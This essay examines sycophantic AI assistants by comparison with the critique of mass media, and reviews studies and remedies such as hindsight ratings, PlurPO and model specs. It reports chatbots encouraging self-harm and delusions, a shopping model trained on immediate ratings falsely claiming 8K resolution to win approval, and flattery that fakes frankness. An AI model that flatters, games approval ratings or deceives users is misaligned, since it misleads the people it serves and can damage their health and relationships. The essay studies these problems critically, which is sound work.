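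Users and chatbots seemed to reinforce each other's behavior. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. These are correlations, so romance may have prolonged the conversations, or people already absorbed in them may have become romantic. The study also had no comparison group of unharmed users, so it can't show which features distinguish the spirals from other conversations.

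This loop makes the "no correction" premise more plausible for assistants than for television, because the user's mistaken message becomes the input for the next reply. But the loop can also help the user. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Those conversations were meant to change people's minds, whereas the sycophantic chatbot in the model supports whatever the user has just said.

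### A horoscope in the newspaper and in the chat window

Adorno spent part of his return visit to the United States in 1952–53 analysing the astrology column of the *Los Angeles Times*. According to Kumar's *Adorno on Astrology*, Adorno did this by working out what sort of reader the column was written for. The columnist couldn't know who was reading, so the advice had to suit a type of person.

Such a column might warn everyone born under Gemini that a friend's criticism comes from envy. Readers may enjoy the thought, but they know that roughly a twelfth of the population has received the same warning. If an assistant gives that warning to a woman who has just described a quarrel with her friend Anna about an unpaid loan, it becomes a judgement about Anna, and the woman may stop speaking to her because of it.

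Arendt's test for alteration does not distinguish the two cases, because the wording is the same. But in a conversation, a particular person has asked for advice and intends to use it, which makes the gap premise more serious for an assistant. A pleasing falsehood in a newspaper mostly wastes a reader's time, but the same falsehood in reply to a request for advice can lead someone to lose a friend.

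Words can seem personal without being tailored to the reader. In 1949 the psychologist B.R. Forer gave a class of students a personality test, then gave them all the same list of statements as their "results". The students rated the list as 85% true or somewhat true of themselves, Kaye recounts in *Valuing the Irrational*. Other researchers had repeated the finding many times by the mid-1980s, according to Dickson and Kelly's review *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment* (1985). In-Mind's *Horoscopes* attributes it to vague wording. When a statement says you want "other people" to like you, you make it fit by deciding which people it means.

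All of Forer's students believed that the list was about them, so his result can't show how much that belief contributed. Newspaper readers can also fit a horoscope to themselves. *The effect of horoscopes on women's relationships* describes research in which people who knew the description of their star sign rated it as more accurate than the descriptions of the other eleven. It also cites a finding that people look for predictions that fit their horoscopes and ignore those that don't. The column and the assistant therefore differ in degree. The assistant itself fits the advice to the user, using facts the user has supplied, and the user has less reason to suspect that the advice would suit anyone else just as well.

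People do act on what chatbots tell them. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. On its advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Users in Moore and colleagues' study sent 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, but encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%.

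Acting on advice can also expose its faults, as when a cook follows a bad recipe and then tastes the dish. But someone who ends a friendship on bad advice may never learn that the advice was bad, because they no longer talk to the friend who could have explained the mistake.

### No critics and fewer second opinions

When a network films a novel, reviewers and viewers all discuss the same film, and people who have read the book can point out what changed. An assistant's reply is private, so no reviewers discuss it. Two users who compare their experiences with an assistant are comparing different replies to different questions, and each may conclude that the other worded the question badly. The public ridiculed the flattering update of April 2025 only because users posted their conversations.

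Outsiders can still check an assistant by sending it test messages. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so independent auditors could find it by comparing answers to the same prompts over time. This works best for a bias that affects everyone, and would be less likely to reveal flattery that depends on months of one person's history, which the auditors don't have.

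Most people have friends or relatives who can tell them when an assistant has been too kind, but the assistant's flattery could make them less inclined to ask. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* describes an experiment in which 592 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI, then imagined discussing it with someone they would normally confide in. Those who had used the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make that person understand them. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. The effects were small, at 0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations.

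The same team followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most had twelve conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, on topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, users of the sycophantic AI were almost as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral AI. They spent no less time with other people and felt just as well understood by them.

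The study compares two artificial extremes. Its neutral AI had a second step that removed any validating language, so it was probably cooler than the assistants people normally use. But the neutral AI did not criticise users either, so the study can isolate the effect of flattery better than Cheng's experiments, which compared endorsement with criticism. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, talking once to the sycophantic AI about a conflict did not make users blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than talking to the neutral one. This suggests that some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may have come from criticism making people less sure of themselves, although the two teams measured slightly different things.

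Three weeks may be too short for people to change whom they spend time with. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots more intensively, for companionship or to confide in, spent less time with others in person, and those who did so had lower well-being. The associations were modest, with standardised coefficients of around 0.15, where 1 would be a perfect relationship.

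Zhang and colleagues interpret this as chatbots displacing human company. But they measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so loneliness could equally have led people to the chatbots. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants also did not take part in the follow-up. The three-week experiment is better evidence of cause, and it found no loss of human contact. So far, the evidence that flattery makes human company a little less satisfying is stronger than the evidence that it replaces human company.

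### Interrupting everyday life

Baran and Davis list disruption of everyday life among the consequences of the culture industry. The most direct reports of such disruption from AI assistants come from people who can't stop using them. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments in which people described their own compulsive use of chatbots. Of the 197 that mentioned symptoms, 55% described a preoccupation with the chatbot and 32% described conflict with other activities. One user neglected schoolwork and spent whole days writing prompts and reading the resulting stories.

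Shen and colleagues identified three patterns: 125 people were absorbed in role-play, 86 had formed an attachment to a companion, and 13 couldn't stop asking questions. Flattery was part of the attraction for some, including one person with low self-esteem who described getting hooked on constant compliments. But the researchers think the main attraction was the experience of getting exactly what you want with almost no effort, which they call the "AI Genie". If they are right, an assistant that never flattered anyone could still disrupt people's lives, because it can tailor a story to one reader and continue it indefinitely.

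The researchers selected people who said they had the problem, so these posts can't establish how common it is. They do show a form of disruption that television could produce only weakly, because a viewer who finished a favourite series in 1985 had to wait for the next one.

### Asking to be contradicted

A user can also reply that an answer is too kind and ask for a list of objections. A television viewer who dislikes a happy ending can switch it off or write to the network, but can't get a different ending right away. This difference is the best reason to think that the "no correction" premise is weaker for assistants than for mass media.

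Socrates would be the ideal user in this respect. In Plato's *Gorgias*, he says that he would be as glad for someone to refute him as to refute someone else, and that he considers being refuted the greater benefit because it rids him of a false opinion. Few people welcome correction so consistently. In another experiment by the team that studied human contact, 500 people had short conversations with unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs and then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen 54.6% of the time. Their main reasons were that they felt understood and found the conversation easy. People who preferred the challenging AI more often cited the objectivity of its advice.

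A large minority therefore rejected the flattering option when they could compare it with something else. In most conversations people have nothing to compare, and they have to suspect flattery before they think of asking for criticism. Even suspicion isn't always enough. Chandra and colleagues note that both Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to believe he had made a mathematical discovery, eventually suspected that their chatbots were flattering them, yet both continued to spiral.

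Criticism that someone asks for can be a kind of flattery. Plutarch compares a friend's frankness to honey on a sore, which stings but also cleans. He warns that flatterers fake frankness too, because people expect it of a friend. An assistant tuned on approval could learn to do something similar. If a user asks for harsh feedback on a novel whose plot makes no sense, the assistant might complain only about the commas, which would seem honest and hurt very little.

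Plutarch's test for a flatterer is to pretend to change your mind and see whether the flatterer changes with you. It works better on an assistant than on a courtier, who would remember the first conversation and might recognise the test. A user can argue the opposite side in a new conversation, where the assistant has no memory of the first, and compare the two answers within a minute.

### Where feeds belong

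A personally ranked feed is between a broadcast and a conversation, because the selection fits one person but the posts themselves do not.

| | Broadcast | Feed | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What fits the individual | Nothing | The choice and order of posts | The reply itself |
| Who supplies the material | Producers | Other users | Largely the user |
| How soon a reaction changes what follows | Weeks or months | Seconds to days | The next reply |
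| Whom the words address | The public | A writer's followers | This user |
| Who else sees it | Everyone watching | Others see each post, but not the same sequence | Usually nobody |
| What an objector can do | Complain or switch off | Comment in public or hide posts | Ask for a different answer |

Evidence from feeds is therefore most relevant to assistants on tailoring and feedback. The feed that Milli and colleagues simulated, whose content agreed more with its readers' views, is much like a personally tuned assistant that drops corrections for people who dislike them. The X users who began following accounts the algorithm had shown them were in a slower version of the feedback loop that occurs in a conversation.

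Social media feeds are a poor guide to what happens in private conversations. If a post claims that vaccines are dangerous, a stranger can comment with a link to better evidence, and the next reader may see it. If an assistant tells a worried parent the same thing, nobody else is there to correct it.

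## Whether the remedies for mass media work for assistants

Governments and publishers have spent decades trying to fix the faults critics found in mass media. They paid for programmes the market would not supply, kept advertising staff away from editors, wrote duties into broadcasting law and labelled misleading material. Each remedy has a rough counterpart for AI assistants, but most of the original remedies relied on many people receiving the same material.

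### Public money and a duty to inform

The BBC has received most of its money from a licence fee since the 1920s, and its charter requires it to inform, educate and entertain. The fee doesn't rise with each programme's audience, so the BBC can serve the few viewers in Steiner's example who want science.

*Media System, Public Knowledge and Democracy* (Curran et al., 2009) compared Denmark, Finland, Britain and the United States. Danes and Finns, who had the strongest public television, knew the most about public affairs, and Americans knew the least. These countries also differ in schooling and much else, so the comparison is weak evidence of cause. Public television could plausibly have increased people's knowledge, though, because its channels put the news in the middle of the evening, between popular programmes, where people saw it without looking for it.

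Public funding gives power to whoever controls the money. Italian political parties divided RAI's channels among themselves for years, and in July 2025 the US Congress took back $1.1 billion it had promised to public broadcasting.

A publicly funded assistant is possible, since Swiss universities released Apertus, an open language model built with public money, in 2025. Such an assistant wouldn't need to win renewals, although managers defending its budget might still point to its thumbs-up ratings. The bigger problem is that a conversation has no evening schedule in which to place informative programmes. A user who asks for a recipe doesn't want an explanation of the national budget, and even the researchers who secretly tried to bring up basic income seldom managed it. The duty to inform would therefore shrink to a duty to answer well, for example by mentioning the other side of a dispute.

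### A wall around the editors

American newspapers traditionally kept advertising staff out of the newsroom so that reporters could investigate a department store even if it bought full-page advertisements. This separation was mostly a custom, and publishers sometimes violated it. In 1999 the *Los Angeles Times* published a magazine issue about the Staples Center, a new sports arena, and split the advertising profits with the arena without telling its journalists. More than 300 of them signed a protest, and the publisher apologised.

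The equivalent of separating a newspaper's newsroom from its advertising department would be to keep advertising and growth targets away from the people who train the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) includes a similar commitment to benefit users rather than pursue revenue or time on the site that does them no good.

Separating the staff who train an assistant from advertisers can stop a hotel chain from buying praise, but it can't stop flattery. The pressure to flatter comes from users, through the clicks and A/B test results that the training staff collect themselves. News publishers had the same weakness, since clicks could push Upworthy toward gloomier headlines without any request from an advertiser.

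A more useful wall would separate judgements of behaviour from measures of popularity. In April 2025 OpenAI's testers had doubts about the flattering update, but the company released it because the A/B results were good. Testers with a veto could have stopped the release. This remedy can still apply to conversation, because testers can examine a model before its release. Outsiders would still have trouble telling whether the company respected the veto.

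### Legal duties, vague and exact

From 1949 the US Federal Communications Commission's Fairness Doctrine required stations to cover controversial public issues and air contrasting views. The commission abandoned the policy in 1987 after concluding that stations were avoiding controversy so that they wouldn't have to give anyone airtime to reply.

In 1990 Congress required television stations to serve children's educational needs but didn't say how much programming that took. Some stations listed cartoons such as *The Jetsons* as educational. In 1996 the Federal Communications Commission set a guideline of three hours a week of programs designed to teach, so it could at least count the hours.

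Most chatbot laws so far concern companions, children and disclosure. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break every three hours. Legislators removed the provision aimed most directly at engagement, which would have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do.

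New York already requires companion apps to remind users of all ages that they are not talking to a human. Another New York bill, S9051B, would stop AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed banning companies from designing human-like chatbots to replace users' social lives or make them addicted.

Flattery itself is harder to regulate. In December 2025, attorneys general from dozens of American states warned AI companies that sycophantic and delusional outputs might break existing laws, and asked for safety tests and independent audits. The European Union's AI Act bans "purposefully manipulative" techniques that cause significant harm, but the ban may not cover flattery that nobody intended.

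Duties on content are harder to enforce for assistants than for broadcasters. A broadcasting regulator can watch the programme that a viewer complained about, but a regulator enforcing a duty on an assistant's individual replies would have to read private conversations. It could instead require companies to publish test results, such as how often an assistant tells both people in a quarrel that they were not at fault when each describes it separately. That figure would be as easy to measure as a quota of three hours of children's television a week, but companies could train their models to do well on the test without improving their advice elsewhere.

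### A banner above the chat

Labels are meant to change how people receive a product without changing the product itself. Fact-checkers' warnings have made people less likely to believe and share false content. Other labels have been less effective. Since 2017, France has required advertisers to label photographs in which they have altered a model's figure, but in most experiments such labels have not made viewers feel better about their own bodies. Media education has also had mixed results. *Media Literacy Interventions*, by Se-Hoon Jeong, Hyunyi Cho and Yoori Hwang (2012), pooled 51 evaluations and found much larger gains in what people knew about media than in how they behaved.

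Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested labels on a flattering assistant. They had 2,610 people discuss a real dispute, such as one about excluding someone, with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. As in the live chats run by Cheng and colleagues, the model had instructions to take the user's side. Only the banner above the chat varied:

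- One group saw no banner.
- Another saw "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- A third saw a warning that the chatbot was AI and might agree with and validate them even when they were wrong.
- The last group saw the same warning, plus a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the two longer warnings changed people's answers compared with no banner.

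| Outcome | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of returning | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief in being right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

People who saw a warning trusted the chatbot a little less, but they were about as sure they had been right and no more willing to make amends.

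The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The longest warning reduced perceived objectivity by 0.11 and belief in being right by 0.09, although only the first result is statistically significant. Both reductions are below 0.15, which the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about. For willingness to repair, the longest warning can't have helped by more than about 0.09. The experiment is good evidence that warnings do little, but a small, worthwhile benefit remains possible because the data are consistent with reductions in belief in being right of up to about 0.20.

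Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons. The warnings left people feeling just as understood, validated and cared for, and flattery may work through those feelings rather than through a judgement about the chatbot's reliability. People may also accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them. Or a warning may make them think they understand the system, which can increase their reliance on it. Earlier research found that flattery from humans can work even on people who recognise it as insincere.

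Labels are also harder to apply to conversation. A fact-checker labels a particular claim after checking it, but nobody reads an assistant's reply before it appears, so the banner can only warn about flattery in general. A second model could check each reply and add a note saying, for example, that the reply left out the sister's reasons. This might work better, though the experiment didn't test it. But a company that could detect the omission could correct the reply instead.

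These results matter for the California and New York laws because the disclosure they require resembles the plain label. Disclosure may still help people who would otherwise think they were talking to a human.

### Ratings after the outcome

Developers can change an assistant's habits by changing what they reward, which gives them more direct control than broadcasters ever had over a programme. The simplest change is to rely less on approval. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots in live use, describes problems with training directly on predicted thumbs-up clicks. Users tended to skip the button after a clarifying question and press it after the final answer, so models of their clicks favoured long answers over questions. They also tended to click at the end of conversations, as Meta AI's users did with hearts. After an experiment failed, the team stopped training directly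 on these predictions and used them only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies. This reduces the pressure to give users whatever they like in the moment but doesn't remove it.

A developer can also ask for the rating later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a shopping assistant that knew the features of three products and advised a customer who didn't. With ordinary preference tuning, raters judge the conversation before they know how the purchase turned out, so an assistant can raise its rating by making the customer too optimistic. One model trained this way told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the options had 8K resolution, when none did.

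In the alternative method, the rater judges the advice only after the customer has decided what to buy and another model has simulated the result. Falsely claiming that the television is 8K doesn't improve the assistant's rating, because the rater learns that it isn't. The researchers used a large language model in place of human raters during training, then tested the finished assistants on 200 people, who rated the advice before and after learning whether the product met their requirements.

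| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The value of the decision was −1 for a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. A developer who collected only the first rating would have thought the two assistants equally good.

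This strongly supports the gap premise and the claim that better feedback can narrow the gap. But simulating what happens after someone leaves a marriage is far harder than checking whether a television has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant has no incentive to distort the simulator's mistakes, because its reply doesn't influence them. The mistakes can still affect training. If the simulator wrongly assumes that most apologies fail, the assistant will learn to advise against apologising. Hindsight training also reduced flattery in general only slightly. On a separate sycophancy test, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the hindsight version 0.667.

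Waiting for real outcomes removes the need for a simulator. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, tested a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot's advice, then prompts them again when it detects a related event. If someone has asked ChatGPT about a trip, a booking confirmation in their email can trigger the second prompt. Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 of their conversations, and they gave second ratings for 71. Their trust in the advice changed significantly, mostly downwards, often after they had checked other sources.

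Eight people are too few to show how often this happens, but the study does show that researchers can collect delayed ratings. The drawback is that software has to monitor a person's browsing and email. Gebreegziabher and colleagues keep the browsing data on the user's computer unless the user agrees to share it, but a company doing this for millions of users would still learn a great deal about their lives. The software would also miss decisions that leave no trace in browsing or email, such as deciding not to call a sister.

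### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, developers can train an assistant without relying on anyone's opinion. A program can run the assistant's code, or check its arithmetic against the correct answer, and reward only what passes, so flattery doesn't raise the score. This method departs most completely from ratings, and it covers many of the tasks that businesses pay for.

*Learning through Discernment* (2026), which studies a small model that learns from its user, recommends trusting the user's verdict only when the user can check the result, and mixing in verified outcomes where they exist. It also suggests learning from what people do. Someone who has given up on a shopping assistant may thank it politely but won't buy anything, and a returned item or a cancelled booking may later reveal bad advice. Actions are biased evidence too, since people also replied to posts they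 hated in their feeds.

Checkable answers do little directly to improve personal advice, and training on facts may not carry over to it. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that agreeing with a user's factual mistakes and endorsing a user's conduct involve different mechanisms inside a model. If so, an assistant could become excellent at mathematics and still side with every user who describes a family dispute.

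### Written principles

Developers can also write principles for how an assistant should behave and have a model judge replies against them. Anyone can then read the principles and object to them, which is impossible when preferences are only implicit in users' clicks.

Written principles don't guarantee that a model will follow them, however. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI has since released tests of how well its models follow the document (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). A principle can also cause the fault it is meant to prevent, as the criteria for social harmony did when they rewarded leaving users' mistakes uncorrected.

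In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the values include honesty and human agency, that is, strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

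Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passages most relevant to the problem of seeking approval. OpenAI writes that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails to use its abilities where people need them most. It also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user wants to send an angry email, ChatGPT can point out that they might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of their regret as a decision they have made.

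Anthropic's constitution for Claude also rejects flattery, and it is more explicit about reliance. It accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". A programmer who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and in that case relying on Claude is fine. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it but also care whether they have people to turn to.

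The two companies say much the same about flattery, though Mowshowitz thinks their approaches differ, with OpenAI setting rules of action and Anthropic emphasising character. OpenAI emphasises agency, which favours raising a concern about reliance and leaving the decision to the user. Anthropic asks Claude to estimate what the user would think of the reliance on reflection. This may help Claude notice a dependence the user has never mentioned, but the estimate could be wrong. The companies differ here only in degree, since OpenAI also asks its models to consider how users might respond if shown information they had overlooked.

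### Giving the other people a veto

The Fairness Doctrine required stations to air contrasting views. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues developed a way to train something similar into an assistant, called pluralistic preference optimization, or PlurPO. It works in four steps:

1. A model reads a request for advice and lists the people whom the user's conduct affects. When a researcher asks whether to have AI write their reviews of other people's papers, the list includes the papers' authors. The model keeps the three most relevant people.
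2. The assistant writes ten possible replies, some of them from those people's points of view.
3. The model classifies each reply as endorsing the user or pushing back, then simulates whether each person, including the user, would accept or veto it.
4. Training favours replies that everyone accepts over replies that anyone vetoes.

PlurPO doesn't count votes, so three people can't outvote one who would suffer. The researchers trained small models from four families and reported these results:

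| Test | Before | After | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice: gap between the model's and humans' rate of endorsement | 17.8 points | 8.0 points | 0 |
| Stated plans to do harm: endorsed | 34.4% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Forum posts whose writer the forum blamed: model cleared the writer | 75.0% | 34.1% | 0% |
| Same quarrel told by each side: model cleared both | 62.9% | 26.6% | 0% |

The first two rows leave out replies that took no explicit side. However, an assistant can't solve the problem by always staying neutral. The researchers trained one to do this. When a user admitted to cheating on a girlfriend, it replied that the user's feelings were valid, while the version trained with PlurPO called cheating a betrayal of trust.

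One drawback is that the improved assistant also blamed more users whom the forum had cleared. But when both sides described the same quarrel, its mistakes didn't noticeably lean towards blame. Some trained models also began to answer as if they were one of the people involved, describing their own hurt feelings, until a further round of training corrected this. The method needs a lot of computing power, but examples produced with an 8-billion-parameter model also improved a 32-billion-parameter one.

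Under the Fairness Doctrine, real opponents could complain about a station, whereas PlurPO simulates the other side from what the user wrote. If a user leaves out why their sister was angry, the simulation may leave it out too. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that the simulations may contain stereotypes and that Reddit's verdicts don't represent every culture. They also didn't test the trained models on users. Cheng's participants rated criticism lower than endorsement, so a company that adopted PlurPO might lose some popularity.

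Users can get some of the benefit even if the model isn't retrained. The researchers found that adding the words "Be critical" to a request was surprisingly effective, but the user has to think to add them.

### The charge of paternalism

John Reith, the BBC's first head, wrote in 1924 that "few know what they want, and very few what they need". A company that trains an assistant to give people less of what they approve of seems to take the same view. Adults are entitled to enjoy praise, and the company has no obvious authority to decide what is good for them.

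The paternalism objection is weaker against honesty than against control. An assistant that calls a business plan unsound leaves the user free to go ahead. A chatbot interferes more if it refuses to discuss the plan, or interrupts an adult every three hours with a reminder to rest. Paternalism means overriding someone for their own good, so protecting other people isn't paternalism. The veto PlurPO gives the sister, for example, is meant to protect her rather than the user.

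A user's approval isn't the same as what the user wants. A user can ask for a frank opinion and then click to approve praise, just as a person can watch more videos than they meant to. Training on that click then favors praise over the frankness the user asked for. The shopping experiment supports this distinction. On average, participants lowered their ratings once they learned whether the product met their requirements, although nobody had told them that the flattering advice was bad for them.

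Considered wishes aren't a perfect guide either. In hindsight, people may mark down good advice that had an unlucky result, and they won't mark down bad advice if they never discover the harm it did, as when it led them to end a friendship by mistake. A later judgment is better than an immediate one mainly when the person has learned something in between.

To try to respect users' wishes, Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one optional mode that aims at long-term well-being, and to let users pick an assistant that carries out requests, thinks things through with them or challenges them. The assistant would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it or switch modes. Companies would also have to disclose what each mode aims at, which is more informative than a general banner about AI.

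They concede that choice doesn't remove all paternalism, since a company still decides which mode comes first and what to call it. Choice also may not reduce sycophancy. When people could choose between assistants in the earlier experiment, more than half picked the sycophantic one, and those who most need a challenge may be the least likely to ask for it. A company could make them more likely to choose a frank assistant by asking how frank they want it to be when they sign up, before they have a quarrel to describe. It could let them change the answer later.
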